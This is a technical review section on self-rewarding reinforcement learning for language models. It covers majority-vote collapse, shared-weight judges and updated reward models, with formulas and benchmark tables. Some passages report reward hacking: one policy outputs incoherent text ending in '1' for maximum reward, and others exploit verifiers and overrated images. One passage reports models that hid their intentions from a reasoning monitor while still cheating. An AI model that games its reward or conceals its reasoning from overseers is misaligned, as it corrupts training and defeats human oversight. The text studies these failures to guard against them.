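The mean reward error is the average distance between the reward given and the true one. Under the hard rule, nine of the ten rewards are off by 1, so the error is 0.9. Under the soft rule, it is (6 × 0.6 + 3 × 0.7 + 1 × 0.1)/10, or 0.58. GRPO's rescaling removes most of the benefit of this lower error. Both rules push the common mistake up by almost the same amount and push the right answer down.

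If training moves the split to nine wrong and one right, the errors become 1.0 and 0.90. Both rules now give the same signals, +0.33 for each wrong answer and −3 for the right one. Once all ten answers agree, every signal is zero, so the mistake remains.

He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, worked out how quickly this happens. If $p$ is the probability of the majority answer and $\beta$ the strength of the KL penalty, one complete update under the hard rule gives

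$$p' = \frac{p\,e^{1/\beta}}{p\,e^{1/\beta} + 1 - p}$$

With $\beta = 1$, two such updates would take the wrong answer from 60% to about 92%. A real training step covers only part of that distance. He and colleagues prove that if the majority answer never changes and every step makes it more likely, the policy ends up always giving the answer that was most common at the start. They also trained a model on 25 mathematics problems, one at a time, with a confidence reward. On 22 of them, training only strengthened the model's preference for its initial answer, whether or not that answer was correct.

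### Measuring the self-confirming loop

Tan, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Self-Confirming Loop*, describe the process as a loop. A confident mistake earns a high reward, which makes the mistake more likely, which raises the confidence that earned the reward. They propose three measures of it. Let $r_i$ be the reward used in training, $r_i^*$ the true reward, and $\tilde r_i$ the reward that the policy would have given the answer by its own rule. Noise and coupling are

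$$\rho_{\text{noise}} = \frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G} |r_i - r_i^*|, \qquad \rho_{\text{selfbias}} = 1 - \frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G} |r_i - \tilde r_i|$$

Noise is the mean reward error from the example. Coupling is 1 whenever a single policy supplies its own rewards by voting, because $r_i$ and $\tilde r_i$ are then equal.

The third measure, skew, compares under-reward with over-reward. Let $U$ be the average amount by which rewards fall short of the true ones, $O$ the average amount by which they exceed them, and $p_t$ the share of right answers:

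$$\rho_{\text{symbias}} = \frac{U}{O} - \frac{p_t}{1-p_t}$$

If the judge misgraded right and wrong answers at the same rate, $U/O$ would equal the ratio of right answers to wrong ones, and the skew would be zero. A negative skew means that over-reward dominates.

This measure is easy to misread because neither voting rule can produce a negative skew, the sign of over-reward, on a single question. In the ten-answer example under the hard rule, $U$ is 0.3 and $O$ is 0.6, so the skew is 0.50 − 0.43, or +0.07. That nominally indicates under-reward, although six wrong answers received full marks. The over-reward appears only when one adds up the counts from several questions before dividing. If the policy gets a second question right all ten times, there are 13 right answers and 7 wrong ones in total, and the skew becomes 3/6 − 13/7, or −1.36.

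### Which reward errors do the most harm

To separate the three factors, Tan and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on 375,000 synthetic arithmetic problems with known answers. They started with correct rewards, then flipped some at random to set the noise, flipped more of one kind than the other to set the skew, and tied the flips to the policy's current predictions to set the coupling.

More noise slowed learning and lowered the final accuracy, and beyond some level training collapsed. For the same amount of noise, over-reward did more harm than under-reward because it reinforces wrong answers. Coupling helped on questions where the majority was right and hurt where it was wrong. Errors that followed the policy's own predictions did substantially more harm than the same amount of error unrelated to them. This is direct evidence that a judge's independence matters separately from its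 accuracy, at least for arithmetic and a small model.

Tan and colleagues then ran ordinary majority-vote training on the same problems and used the answer key to correct some of the rewards during training.

| Rewards corrected | Final accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 57.6% |
| All under-rewards | 74.8% |
| 10% of over-rewards | 66.6% |
| 30% of over-rewards | 75.4% |
| 50% of over-rewards | 83.1% |
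| All over-rewards | 96.0% |

The comparison somewhat exaggerates the difference between the two kinds of error. When a wrong result wins the vote, it has at least as many answers behind it as the right one, so there are more over-rewards to correct. The last row is still striking because the model reached 96% by learning only from questions on which its majority was already right. On a question with a wrong majority, removing the over-rewards leaves every answer with a reward of zero, so GRPO gives the model nothing to learn from. Consistent with this, *When Self-Belief Misleads* (2026) reports that an idealized strategy for choosing which questions get true labels substantially reduced collapse.

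Without corrections, noise built up over training, the balance drifted toward over-reward, and accuracy levelled off early. Tan and colleagues also tried rewards from a language model's verdicts, which lowered the coupling overall but could leave it high on wrong answers. Such a judge may disagree with the policy fairly often and still approve the policy's confident mistakes, where disagreement would be most useful.

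### Pooling rewards over several policies

The remedy that Tan and colleagues propose is to let several policies vote together. In the standard version, two policies each write eight answers to a question. The pooled answers determine the majority, and the reward mixes the hard and soft rules:

$$r_i = (1-\alpha)\,\bar p_{\ell_i} + \alpha\,\mathbb{1}[\ell_i = m]$$

Here $\bar p$ is the average of the policies' answer frequencies, and $\alpha$ is the pooled confidence in the majority answer, which also depends on the individual token probabilities. When the policies disagree, $\alpha$ falls, minority answers keep more of their reward, and fewer of the majority's answers enter the update. Each policy trains on a different part of the questions, which helps keep the policies different. Finally, the researchers merge the policies' weights into one model.

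They tested the method with Qwen2.5-Math-7B on DAPO-Math-17K, a collection of about 17,000 competition problems, and evaluated the results on six other sets of math problems.

| Source of the reward | Average accuracy | Problems solved at least once in eight attempts |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 25.7% | 54.8% |
| Language model's verdicts | 13.4% | 22.5% |
| Soft rule | 27.1% | 31.6% |
| Hard rule | 33.0% | 47.1% |
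| Self-certainty | 33.7% | 48.3% |
| Co-rewarding | 35.3% | 51.2% |
| Pooled policies | 37.5% | 52.8% |
| Verified answers | 38.9% | 55.5% |

Co-rewarding, the best earlier method, checks for agreement across different wordings of a question. The pooled method scored 2.2 percentage points higher (6.2% in relative terms) and came within 1.4 points (3.6%) of training on verified answers. The gap to verified answers was much wider on the arithmetic problems, where four pooled policies reached 71.5%, compared with 60.4% for the best other self-rewarding method and 93.2% for training on verified answers.

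The last column shows that every method without verified answers reduced the number of problems the model solved at least once, compared with before training. Average accuracy does not reflect this loss. It can happen as in the ten-answer example, where a right answer that starts at three in ten falls to one in ten and may then disappear.

Training on the verdicts did worst of all, leaving the model with half the accuracy it had before training. Much may depend on how hard the answers are to check. He et al. had Qwen3 models verify their own solutions to Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target, and whose solutions are far easier to check than competition proofs. Reward accuracy dropped around step 200 as the policy began to exploit the verifier, but it then recovered, and the share of puzzles the model actually solved kept rising.

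All the pooled policies started from the same weights, so at the outset they were the same model sampled twice, and the pooled vote was only 0.5 percentage points more accurate than the policies' individual votes. Separate training made the policies diverge, and the advantage of pooling grew to 4.9 points about 40% of the way through training, then shrank to 2.1 points by the end.

The shared base limits which mistakes pooling can correct. Suppose we add a second policy to the example, and it gives the right answer seven times and the common wrong answer three times. The right answer then wins by ten votes to nine. But if the mistake comes from pretraining, the second policy is likely to make it too. If its answers also split six, three and one, the same wrong answer wins with the same share of the vote. Eisenstein and colleagues found the same limit in reward models with shared pretraining.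 Tan and colleagues did not pool policies from different bases, so their results do not show how much of the remaining gap comes from the shared base.

Other remedies work within a single policy. *RESTRAIN* (Yu, Su and colleagues, 2026), for example, uses the whole distribution of answers and penalizes overconfident ones. The survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) concludes that such safeguards reduce the tendency to confirm mistakes, but that the reward still depends on the model's own answers.

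### Early gains and later collapse

The loop takes time to cause damage, and self-training can look very successful before then. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with the hard rule, using 32 answers per question. The model's peak accuracy on three competition tests was about double the base model's. With two of the three training sets, that peak essentially matched the peak from training on verified answers.

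On the third and hardest set, DAPO, accuracy peaked after 400 to 600 steps, at about three-quarters of the accuracy that training with verified answers eventually reached. It then fell sharply, just as the self-assigned reward jumped toward its maximum. By step 1,200 the model was answering every question with a string of incoherent text followed by the number 1. This earns the maximum reward under the hard rule because the model's answers always match.

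*Co-rewarding* (2025) found that after a majority-vote collapse, the model still wrote structured solutions but ended them with a consistent wrong result. The model's scores on other tasks, such as programming, barely changed. Rewards based on confidence did wider damage because they concentrate probability on a small set of words.

Shafayat and colleagues found three ways to delay or avoid the collapse:

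- Stopping early worked well. Accuracy peaked at nearly the same step on every test, so a labelled sample of 1% of the training problems was enough to choose the moment.
- Taking the majority answers once from the unchanged base model, and training on those, gave similar accuracy and much more stable training.
- Training only on the easiest third of the problems prevented collapse for three full passes through them. Selecting problems by the size of the base model's majority worked too, and needs no labels.

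The second result distinguishes a fixed judge from one that changes during training. The base model's votes contain many mistakes, but they are fixed, so the policy cannot change them by making its answers more uniform. Answering 1 to every question therefore earns very little reward.

Later work has mostly confirmed the rise and fall. He et al. compared five agreement and confidence rewards on Qwen3-1.7B-Base and varied the training settings. Nearly every run eventually got worse, and even the most stable combination of settings collapsed after about 1,000 steps. Rewarding the probability of the whole answer led to very short answers, because each extra word lowers that probability, while rewarding low entropy (little uncertainty about each next word) led to repetition. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) found one exception among the models it tested, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B,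 which remained stable on mathematics under majority voting but collapsed after about 200 steps when the reward was self-certainty.

### Why the number of questions matters

He and colleagues also found that collapse depends on how many different questions the model trains on. Over 600 steps, runs with 32 or 128 questions stayed stable, while runs with 512 or more collapsed. This is odd if the model simply locks in its majority answer to each question, because that should happen with any number of questions.

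Ding (2026), in *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement*, explains it by what the questions share. In Ding's model, each question has two possible answers, and the log-odds between them are $z_i = u_i + \lambda v$. The term $u_i$ belongs to question $i$ alone, while $v$ is a preference common to all of them, such as a habit of answering 1, and $\lambda$ is the strength of its effect. Each question trains its own $u_i$ only when its turn comes, so with more questions every $u_i$ grows more slowly. But every question also moves $v$, which keeps its pace. Beyond a critical number of questions, the common preference wins before the individual answers have settled:

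$$N_c \approx \frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{\lambda^2 \,\ln\left[F^*/F(a)\right]}$$

Here $\delta$ is the size of the chance imbalance that triggers the shift, $F(a)$ is how fast a question with initial log-odds $a$ moves toward its own majority, and $F^*$ is the maximum of $F$. With three votes per question, $F = p(1-p)(2p-1)$, where $p$ is the probability of the favoured answer. If $\delta$ and $\lambda$ stay the same, raising the initial $p$ from 60% to 70% makes the critical number about five times larger. This fits the finding that easy problems, on which the model is already fairly sure, delay the collapse.

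Ding confirmed the predictions in simulations. In a small Transformer (the type of network behind language models), removing the shared direction prevented collapse, and restoring it brought collapse back. The theory only roughly predicted which Transformer runs would fail, and Ding did not test it on a full-sized language model.

### When wrong votes cancel out

Some results suggest that training on wrong majority answers does not always make a model's errors worse. He et al. trained a model only on 32 questions chosen because nearly all of its majority answers to them were wrong, and it still improved on two competition tests.

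Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026), in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, argue that the effect of a wrong vote depends on the rest of the batch. A training step adds up the updates from many questions, and a question's own update accounts for less than 1% of the change in the model's answers to it. Wrong votes therefore do lasting harm only if they push the model in a common direction. Let $G$ be the update that verified answers would give, and $E_\perp$ the part of the majority-vote update that points elsewhere. Then

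$$\frac{\|E_\perp\|^2}{\|G\|^2} = \varepsilon\,\frac{s_e^2}{s_g^2}\cdot\frac{1+(\varepsilon B-1)\,\rho_e}{1+(B-1)\,\rho_g}$$

where $B$ is the number of questions in the batch and $\varepsilon$ the share with a wrong majority. The terms $s_e$ and $s_g$ are the typical sizes of a single question's error and of its verified update, and $\rho_e$ and $\rho_g$ measure how well each of these lines up across questions. If the errors have nothing in common, $\rho_e$ is zero and the ratio shrinks toward zero as the batch grows, however many votes are wrong. If they share a direction, some of the misdirection remains at any batch size.

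In five models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters, majority votes at the start of training produced an update in the same direction as verified answers did, within the margin of error. A test on Qwen3-1.7B-Base shows that the kind of error matters. Flipping 20% of the correct rewards at random left the direction unchanged, with an estimated cosine of 1.01 to the verified update (sampling error can push the estimate above 1). Flipping the same share based on answer length reduced the cosine to 0.29. Yue and Vance's finding that preferences about form spread to new questions, while wrong facts mostly do not, is consistent with this result.

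Although the two kinds of training agreed at each step, training on votes improved accuracy less than training on verified answers. After 20 steps with Qwen3-4B-Base, the accuracy of the majority answer on MATH-500 had risen from 74.7% to 77.2% with votes and to 84.5% with verified answers. The errors were also very slightly aligned from one step to the next, so they built up a little faster than chance would predict. The run was far shorter than the hundreds of steps after which Shafayat and colleagues saw collapse.

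The short horizon may explain part of the difference from the results of Tan and colleagues, who found wrong votes so harmful. Their arithmetic problems may also lead to less varied mistakes than competition problems, since a model that mishandles remainders will do so on thousands of questions. Such mistakes add up instead of cancelling out, and the policy and the judge are likely to share them because both were trained from the same base model.

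Wilson and colleagues also disagree with Shafayat and colleagues about fixed labels. They found that votes from the frozen base model delivered far less of the verified update than the current policy's votes, though they were nearly as accurate. But the two studies used different models, and Wilson and colleagues measured the value of a single update, while Shafayat and colleagues measured accuracy over a long run. Fixed labels could well be less useful at each step and still lead to higher accuracy in the end, because the policy cannot shift them toward its own mistakes.

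## Training one set of weights both to answer and to judge

In self-rewarding training, developers mostly hope that a model will become a better judge as it learns to answer better. They can instead train the same weights directly on both skills, using answer keys or ranked answers to grade the model's judgments. This gives the judge outside corrections, but each update to its judging also changes how the model answers.

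A little calculus shows what is at stake. Let $J_{\text{ans}}$ and $J_{\text{judge}}$ measure how well the model answers and judges. A small training step of size $\eta$ that improves judging changes the quality of the answers by about

$$\Delta J_{\text{ans}} \approx \eta\,\nabla J_{\text{ans}} \cdot \nabla J_{\text{judge}}$$

If the gradients for answering and judging point in similar directions, their dot product is positive and training on judging also improves the answers, which researchers call transfer. If the gradients point in opposing directions, training on judging makes the answers worse, which is called interference. The balance between transfer and interference can change during training.

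### What carries over between the two skills

In *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of each Qwen2.5 model to solve mathematics problems and another only to judge whether its own solutions were right. They then tested each copy on both skills. The second copy earned a reward when its verdict matched the answer key, and it was trained on equal numbers of right and wrong solutions so that it could not succeed by always giving the same verdict. The table shows average accuracy on six sets of mathematics problems and accuracy in judging another model's solutions.

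| Model size | Answers, trained to answer | Answers, trained to judge | Judging, untrained | Judging, trained to answer | Judging, trained to judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 20.2% | 21.7% | 45.6% | 46.0% | 62.3% |
| 3 billion | 28.5% | 29.5% | 59.8% | 55.2% | 65.7% |
| 7 billion | 38.9% | 38.4% | 64.5% | 68.8% | 69.5% |

Training the models to judge improved their answers about as much as training them to answer did, and the 7-billion-parameter model needed only a quarter as many tokens per solution. Training them to answer did not reliably improve their judging. It helped the largest model, barely affected the smallest and made the middle one worse. This is a problem for self-rewarding methods that rely on judging to keep up with answering without separate training.

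Training to answer and training to judge may have led to similar answer accuracy partly because neither raised it much. On MATH-500, the smallest model's majority answer was right 52.2% of the time before training, 54.2% after training to answer and 55.2% after training to judge.

Training a model to both answer and judge worked best when the researchers alternated between the two goals. The 7-billion-parameter model averaged 40.3% with alternating phases, 38.9% when trained only to answer, and 37.2% when every step mixed both goals. The drop from 38.9% to 37.2% is weak evidence that the goals interfere with each other, because it came entirely from two small competition sets and mixing did no harm in the smaller models.

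### URPO

Lu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *URPO*, went further by also letting the model reward itself. URPO stands for Unified Reward and Policy Optimization. It uses GRPO on batches that mix three kinds of material:

- Mathematics and programming problems have answers that software can check, so a right answer earns the reward.
- Ranked preferences train the judge. The model sees several existing answers to a question and gives each a score. Its reward is Kendall's $\tau$ between its ranking and the one supplied with the data, so it earns 1 for a perfect match and −1 for the exact reverse.
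- Open instructions have no answer key. The model writes eight answers, then receives all eight in a single prompt and scores them. Those scores become the rewards for the answers.

The first 100 training steps leave out the open instructions, so the model gets some practice judging before its scores count as rewards. The researchers used no KL penalty.

They compared URPO with ordinary GRPO, in which a separate, frozen reward model scored the answers to open instructions. All runs in the next table started from Qwen2.5-7B. The middle columns show the win rate on AlpacaEval 2 and average math accuracy, and the last column shows judging accuracy on RewardBench.

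| Training | Following instructions | Mathematics | Judging |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.6% | 24.7% | 57.2% |
| GRPO with a separate reward model | 42.2% | 32.7% | 83.6% (the reward model) |
| URPO, all three kinds of data | 44.8% | 35.7% | not reported |
| URPO without open instructions | 31.4% | 35.0% | 85.2% |
| URPO without checkable problems | 43.1% | 28.6% | 84.7% |
| URPO without ranked preferences | not reported | not reported | 62.4% |

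On problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition, URPO scored 16.5%, while the policy trained with a separate reward model scored 12.1%. This 36% relative improvement amounts to solving about ten of 60 problems instead of seven. The advantage in mathematics depended on the base model. With Qwen3-8B, URPO did slightly worse on AIME than training with a separate reward model, but better at following instructions. Training collapsed with the standard Llama 3.1 8B, and the researchers switched to a version with extra training on reasoning.

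Without ranked preferences, the model judged only about 5 points better than before any training, even though it still had answer keys for the checkable problems. Lu, Wang and colleagues conclude that a base model cannot become a reliable judge from its own rewards alone and needs human preference data to start with. Their results support the need for outside rankings, but not necessarily human ones, since the rankings came from both people and AI models.

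URPO's best-known result comes from a model that trained without open instructions and so never rewarded itself. It judged better than the reward model it replaced, by 85.2% to 83.6%. The version trained without checkable problems did reward itself and still reached 84.7%, which suggests that self-scoring did no serious harm to judging on this fixed test. The researchers did not measure how well either version judged the policy's newest answers.

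The table also suggests interference between tasks. Training without open instructions lowered the win rate from 41.6% to 31.4%, so practice in judging and mathematics apparently made ordinary answers worse. Adding self-rewarded instructions raised the win rate above its original level.

The reason URPO beat the separate reward model is less clear. Its judge kept learning during training, but its policy was also trained on preference data that the other policy was not. To separate these explanations, the researchers could have trained a policy on the same three kinds of data using scores from a frozen copy of the judge.

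### SPARK

Ranked preferences are expensive to collect, but training on checkable problems produces judging data as a by-product. Ordinary training with an answer key discards each answer after one update. *SPARK* (Liu, Zang and colleagues, 2025) keeps the answers and their verified results and turns them into three further tasks. The model judges whether an answer is right, picks the better of two answers, or, in a task called reflection, checks an answer and corrects it if it is wrong. Because the answers come from the current policy, the judging data include its latest mistakes.

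The next table gives average scores for two 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 models, one that handles only text and one that also handles images. The rows between the untrained model and SPARK give scores after GRPO training on one skill, or on both skills without reflection.

| Training | Text model, mathematics | Text model, judging | Image model, mathematics | Image model, judging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
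| None | 51.2 | 45.3 | 49.1 | 42.0 |
| Answering only | 51.8 | 44.4 | 55.2 | 50.0 |
| Judging only | 51.6 | 42.0 | 53.7 | 51.0 |
| Both, without reflection | 53.2 | 46.0 | 56.5 | 52.7 |
| SPARK | 56.6 | 57.3 | 58.8 | 54.1 |

SPARK raised the image model's score by 9.7 points in mathematics and 12.1 in judging, and by an average of 1.5 points on eight general tests. Much of the gain in mathematics and judging came from training with an answer key, since training only on answering added 6.1 and 8.0 points. The text model's results are stronger evidence for reusing the answers, because training on either skill alone made its judging slightly worse, while SPARK raised its judging score by 12 points.

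The image model also seems to have checked and revised its own answers at test time to reach its mathematics score. When the researchers had the answering-only model do the same, it scored 56.6, which reduces SPARK's advantage from 3.6 points to 2.2.

In SPARK, a fixed rule sets the policy's reward by comparing each answer with the answer key. The model's verdicts never set this reward, although Liu and colleagues describe a loop in which a better judge provides better rewards, which improve the policy and then the judge. Any benefit to the policy from learning to judge must therefore come through the shared weights. The policy also cannot gain by misleading the judge, which makes SPARK useful for studying interference.

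### Drift in a single adapter

Batjargal and Tomuro (2026), in *Co-Evolving Policy and Reward for Code Generation*, tried to carry SPARK over to programming, where running the code replaces the answer key. They used Qwen2.5-Coder-3B-Instruct, a model with about 3 billion parameters, and trained it through a single adapter. An adapter is the set of small matrices that LoRA fine-tuning adds to a frozen model. Where the original model multiplies by a weight matrix $W$, the adapted one uses

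$$W' = W + BA$$

and training changes only $A$ and $B$. If $W$ has 4,000 rows and 4,000 columns, it holds 16 million numbers. With a rank of 16, $B$ is 4,000 by 16 and $A$ is 16 by 4,000, so together they hold only 128,000. The adapter in this study had 29.9 million trainable weights, just under 1% of the model.

In each round, the policy wrote several programs for each of 311 Python problems. A program's reward was the share of its tests that it passed, less a penalty for crashes, syntax errors and timeouts. After the GRPO update, a second phase fine-tuned the same adapter on recycled programs, with the loss

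$$L_{\text{aux}} = 0.02\,\bigl(0.05\,L_{\text{pair}} + 1.0\,L_{\text{reflection}}\bigr)$$

In the pair task, the model judged which of two programs was better. In reflection, it was given a failing program with its error message and trained to write a working one. A comparison run used only the GRPO phase. Success below means passing every test on the first attempt. HumanEval is a set of 164 programming problems that neither run used for training.

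| | Success on HumanEval | Success on held-out problems like the training ones | Training pass rate | KL divergence from the starting model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 79.6% | 63.4% | – | 0 |
| Test results alone, round 5 | 79.6% | 63.6% | 67.2% | 0.0024 |
| SPARK-style training, round 5 | 77.1% | 62.8% | 65.7% | 0.0822 |
| SPARK-style training, round 6 | 77.4% | 63.2% | 69.6% | 0.0957 |

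By the fifth round, SPARK-style training had moved the model about 34 times as far from its starting point, measured by KL divergence, as the comparison run had, despite a stronger KL penalty. Its training pass rate peaked a round later, but its HumanEval score remained below the starting model's. The programs used in its updates shrank from an average of 185 tokens to 86, while those in the comparison run stayed near 180. The comparison run did best after four rounds, at 81.6%, then lost that gain.

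When a self-rewarding model drifts, it may be exploiting its own lenient verdicts, or training for one role may be disrupting the other. In this case the reward came from running the code, so a lenient judge cannot have caused the drift. The likely cause is the extra training on the shared adapter, which suggests that sharing weights can cause drift even when the model does not score itself.

Batjargal and Tomuro suggest that sharing weights is especially difficult in programming. In mathematics, solutions and verdicts can both be reasoning followed by a short answer. In their programming tasks, a solution is a whole program and the answer to a pair question is a single token, so solving and judging train the adapter toward very different kinds of output.

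However, the extra phase was mostly practice in repairing code. The pair task had a twentieth of the weight of reflection, and the researchers dropped the task of marking single programs right or wrong. The repair training didn't achieve its aim, since the model fixed 4 of 34 failing programs before training and 3 of 36 at the end. The study did not measure how accurately the model judged programs, so although it is evidence that the extra phase made the policy worse, it is not evidence that the judge became less independent.

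SPARK-style training also involved more updates, and no comparison run had the same number, so some of the drift may come from the extra training. The main experiment used one small model, one random seed and one configuration. The HumanEval gap at round five is about four problems and could easily disappear with another seed. The differences in KL divergence and program length are much larger and grew over the rounds. In a shorter preliminary study, two other settings also produced more drift than training on test results alone, although one of them scored 80.0% on HumanEval, slightly above the starting model.

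### What sharing weights does to the judge

Chen and Pan (2026), in *Self-Verifier Capture in Unified Visual Generators*, measured the effect on the judge using a model that can both create images and answer questions about them. After the model generated an image, they asked it whether the image matched the prompt and used its score for "Yes" as the reward. They trained the same parts of the policy in two versions, one where the judge kept its original weights and one where it shared the policy's adapter and changed with it. The training method never adjusted the judge directly, so any change in its judgment was a side effect of training the policy.

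Both policies earned higher scores from their judges while making worse images. On GenEval, which tests whether images contain what the prompt asked for, success fell by 7.6 points with the frozen judge and 9.4 points with the shared one. The researchers also tested both judges on a fixed set of good and bad images for the same prompts. The frozen judge ranked the good image higher 81.2% of the time throughout. The shared judge started at the same rate and fell to 63.0%, where guessing would give 50%.

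Most of the loss in image quality therefore happened without any change in the judge, because the policy found images the judge overrated. Sharing weights added a smaller loss and made the judge much worse. When Chen and Pan let the judge follow the policy for 250 steps and then locked its weights, they removed 89% of the effect of sharing, but image quality still fell. In all five seeds, the shared judge's scores diverged further from outside judges' scores than the frozen judge's did in any run.

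The judge in this experiment was not trained to judge during the run. In URPO and SPARK, regular practice with outside answers could correct the damage that policy updates do to the judge, which may be why their judges improved on fixed tests.

### Separate adapters and heads

Developers can avoid much of this interference without loading two full models. They keep one frozen base model and train an adapter for each role:

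$$W_{\text{policy}} = W + B_1A_1, \qquad W_{\text{judge}} = W + B_2A_2$$

The software switches adapters when the model changes roles between judge and policy, so updating one role's adapter doesn't change the other's weights. But this also removes the direct transfer that Chen, Wang and colleagues found. Whether to separate the roles therefore depends on which effect is stronger.

The judge can also have its own head, a small network that converts the model's internal representations into a score. *Learning When Diffusion Language Models Should Regenerate* (2026) builds its judge by adding an adapter and a scoring head to a frozen generator, which writes text by filling in masked words. The two additions increase the number of weights by only about 1%.

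In *Interactive Critique-Revision Training for Reliable Structured LLM Generation*, Yu, Imani and colleagues (2026) trained a generator and a verifier with LoRA on American tax forms, updating each only with its own role's rewards. They rewarded the verifier for objecting to wrong entries and accepting right ones, as checked against the correct forms. With an 8-billion-parameter model, the pair got 57% of entries right, compared with 53% for the untrained generator and 52% to 55% for generators trained alone. Wrong entries that the verifier accepted fell from 55.3% of all entries to 37.2%, though better first answers probably explain part of that drop. The researchers did not test a shared adapter.

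Zeng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Multi-Agent RL Improve LLM Workflows?*, compared training a shared adapter with training separate ones. One of their systems had a generator that answered mathematics and programming questions and an evaluator that could send answers back for revision. Across their systems, separate adapters learned faster and usually reached a higher peak. The researchers traced the difference largely to how the training software averages the loss. It weights each output equally, so each token in a 50-token verdict counts 40 times as much as a token in a 2,000-token solution. This gave the short verdicts too much influence on the shared adapter's training. When the researchers changed the weighting, the shared adapter matched the speed and peak of separate ones. Some of the apparent conflict between answering and judging may therefore come from a setting that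 developers can correct.

The evaluator mainly learned to send back answers that had run out of space, and it was not especially good at finding mistakes. In the two larger models, a fixed rule that sent back such answers worked about as well. The reward depended only on whether the final answer was right, so nothing separately rewarded the evaluator for identifying wrong answers that looked complete.

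Other comparisons suggest that sharing can help for a while or on certain tasks. In *Cross-Agent Learning Signals Enable Coordinated Role-Decomposed LLM Training* (2026), a model that searched for information and then answered questions did slightly better early in training with one adapter for both roles, but separate adapters later did better by a growing margin. In *Stronger-MAS*, Zhao, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained systems that included a programmer and a tester, and concluded that whether sharing works better depends on the task.

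Batjargal and Tomuro think separate adapters are the most promising next step for programming, and knew of no earlier test of them in this kind of training. Such a test should compare them with a shared adapter trained for the same number of updates, and measure how many of the policy's wrong programs the judge accepts. Separate adapters keep each role's updates from changing the other, but they don't prevent mistakes that both roles inherit from the frozen base model.

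## Updating a separate judge on the policy's latest answers

When the judge has its own weights, developers can update it without changing the policy. The main reason to update it is that a fixed judge becomes less reliable as training moves the policy's answers away from the kind the judge was trained to score. Training also makes the answers more alike, and therefore harder to rank.

### Why a fixed judge goes stale

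Similar answers are a problem because training depends on the differences between scores. *Co-Evolving LLM Evaluators and Policies via DynamicRubric* derives this from a simplified picture in which the policy divides its probability among a few answers to one prompt. If answer $i$ has share $\alpha_i$ and the judge gives it the score $E(y_i)$, the expected score is

$$J = \sum_i \alpha_i\, E(y_i)$$

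Moving a small amount of probability $\varepsilon$ from answer $j$ to answer $i$ changes $J$ by

$$\varepsilon\,\bigl[E(y_i) - E(y_j)\bigr]$$

The incentive to favour one answer over another therefore comes entirely from the gap between their scores. The formula holds for any scores, accurate or not, so a wide gap helps only if the better answer has the higher score.

GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the group's scores, so a pair of scores of 0.80 and 0.82 produces the same signals as a pair of 0.2 and 0.8. Narrow gaps therefore don't weaken the update unless they reach zero, but they make it less reliable. Suppose each score has a random error with a standard deviation of 0.1. If one answer's correct score is 0.2 higher than another's, the judge ranks the two correctly 92% of the time. If it is only 0.02 higher, that falls to 56%, and the policy trains mostly on noise.

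How quickly a judge stops distinguishing between a policy's answers depends on how it scores them. *EvoRS* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared a policy's answers before and after 120 training steps. The share of groups in which every answer got the same score rose from 19% to 53% under a fixed checklist, but fell from 50% to 34% under a fixed rubric with continuous scores.

*No More Stale Feedback* (2026) also found that the effect of updating the evaluator depended on the task. It trained agents with a critic, a model that comments on an attempt so that the policy can improve it. On WebShop, a simulated online shop, agents with a frozen critic looked strong early on, but agents whose critic changed with the policy later overtook them. On DeepSearch, updating the critic helped most at the start. Changing the evaluator can also help when the policy's weights are not trained. *The Red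 Queen Gödel Machine* (2026) reports that a search for better AI agents found stronger ones when the evaluator evolved with them.

However, the policy also adapts to the updated judge. Wang and colleagues describe an experiment in which a monitor detected cheating on programming tasks by reading models' written reasoning. When developers made the monitor part of the reward, models learned to hide their intentions while still cheating. An update helps only if the judge learns something true about the new answers. Systems that retrain a separate judge, such as J-Zero, differ mainly in where that information comes from.

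### Mutual-Taught and its labels

Expectation-maximization is a statistical method that alternates between estimating a hidden quantity with the current model and refitting the model to that estimate. *Mutual-Taught for Co-adapting Policy and Reward Models* (Shi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) uses this pattern, treating the answers that people would like best as the hidden quantity.

In the first step, the policy writes five answers to each prompt, the reward model scores them, and the policy trains on the resulting pairs with DPO. In the second step, the policies from before and after this update each answer another set of prompts. The newer policy's answer becomes the preferred one in each pair, and the reward model $r$ trains on these pairs with the loss

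$$-\log \sigma\bigl(r(y_{\text{new}}) - r(y_{\text{old}})\bigr)$$

The labels need no human work because they assume that the newer policy is better. Shi and colleagues justify this by pointing out that the policy has just trained to satisfy the reward model. They also added two safeguards. They keep the checkpoint whose answers most often beat the old policy's, and stop if it wins less than 60% of the time. They also discard pairs in which the older answer scores much higher, meaning by at least one standard deviation of the older answers' scores. Both safeguards use the previous reward model's scores, with these effects on the labels:

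| Previous reward model's scores | Treatment of the pair | Effect on the new reward model |
|---|---|---|
| Newer answer higher | Kept | Strengthens the existing preference |
| Older answer slightly higher | Kept, with the newer answer still preferred | Reverses the existing preference |
| Older answer much higher | Discarded | None |

If the policy has learned to pad its answers because the reward model rewards padding, those pairs fall into the first row and reinforce the error. The reward model can change its preferences only through pairs in the second row, whose labels depend entirely on the assumption that newer answers are better. That assumption seems somewhat informative. When Shi and colleagues instead used the previous reward model to label every pair, the new reward model did slightly better on RewardBench, but the policy did worse on AlpacaEval 2.

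The policy was Llama-3-8B-Instruct, and the reward model was also built on Llama 3 8B. Both were updated, but each reward model update restarted from the model's original weights and mixed in pairs that the original reward model had labelled. This limits how far errors can build up through the weights.

The policy's length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2 rose from 23.1% to 54.1% after two policy updates with a reward model update between them. Three rounds of DPO with the original reward model reached 47.2%, despite training the policy on 50% more prompts. The reward model's average score on RewardBench rose from 84.7 to 87.0 over two updates, with almost all of the gain coming from reasoning questions.

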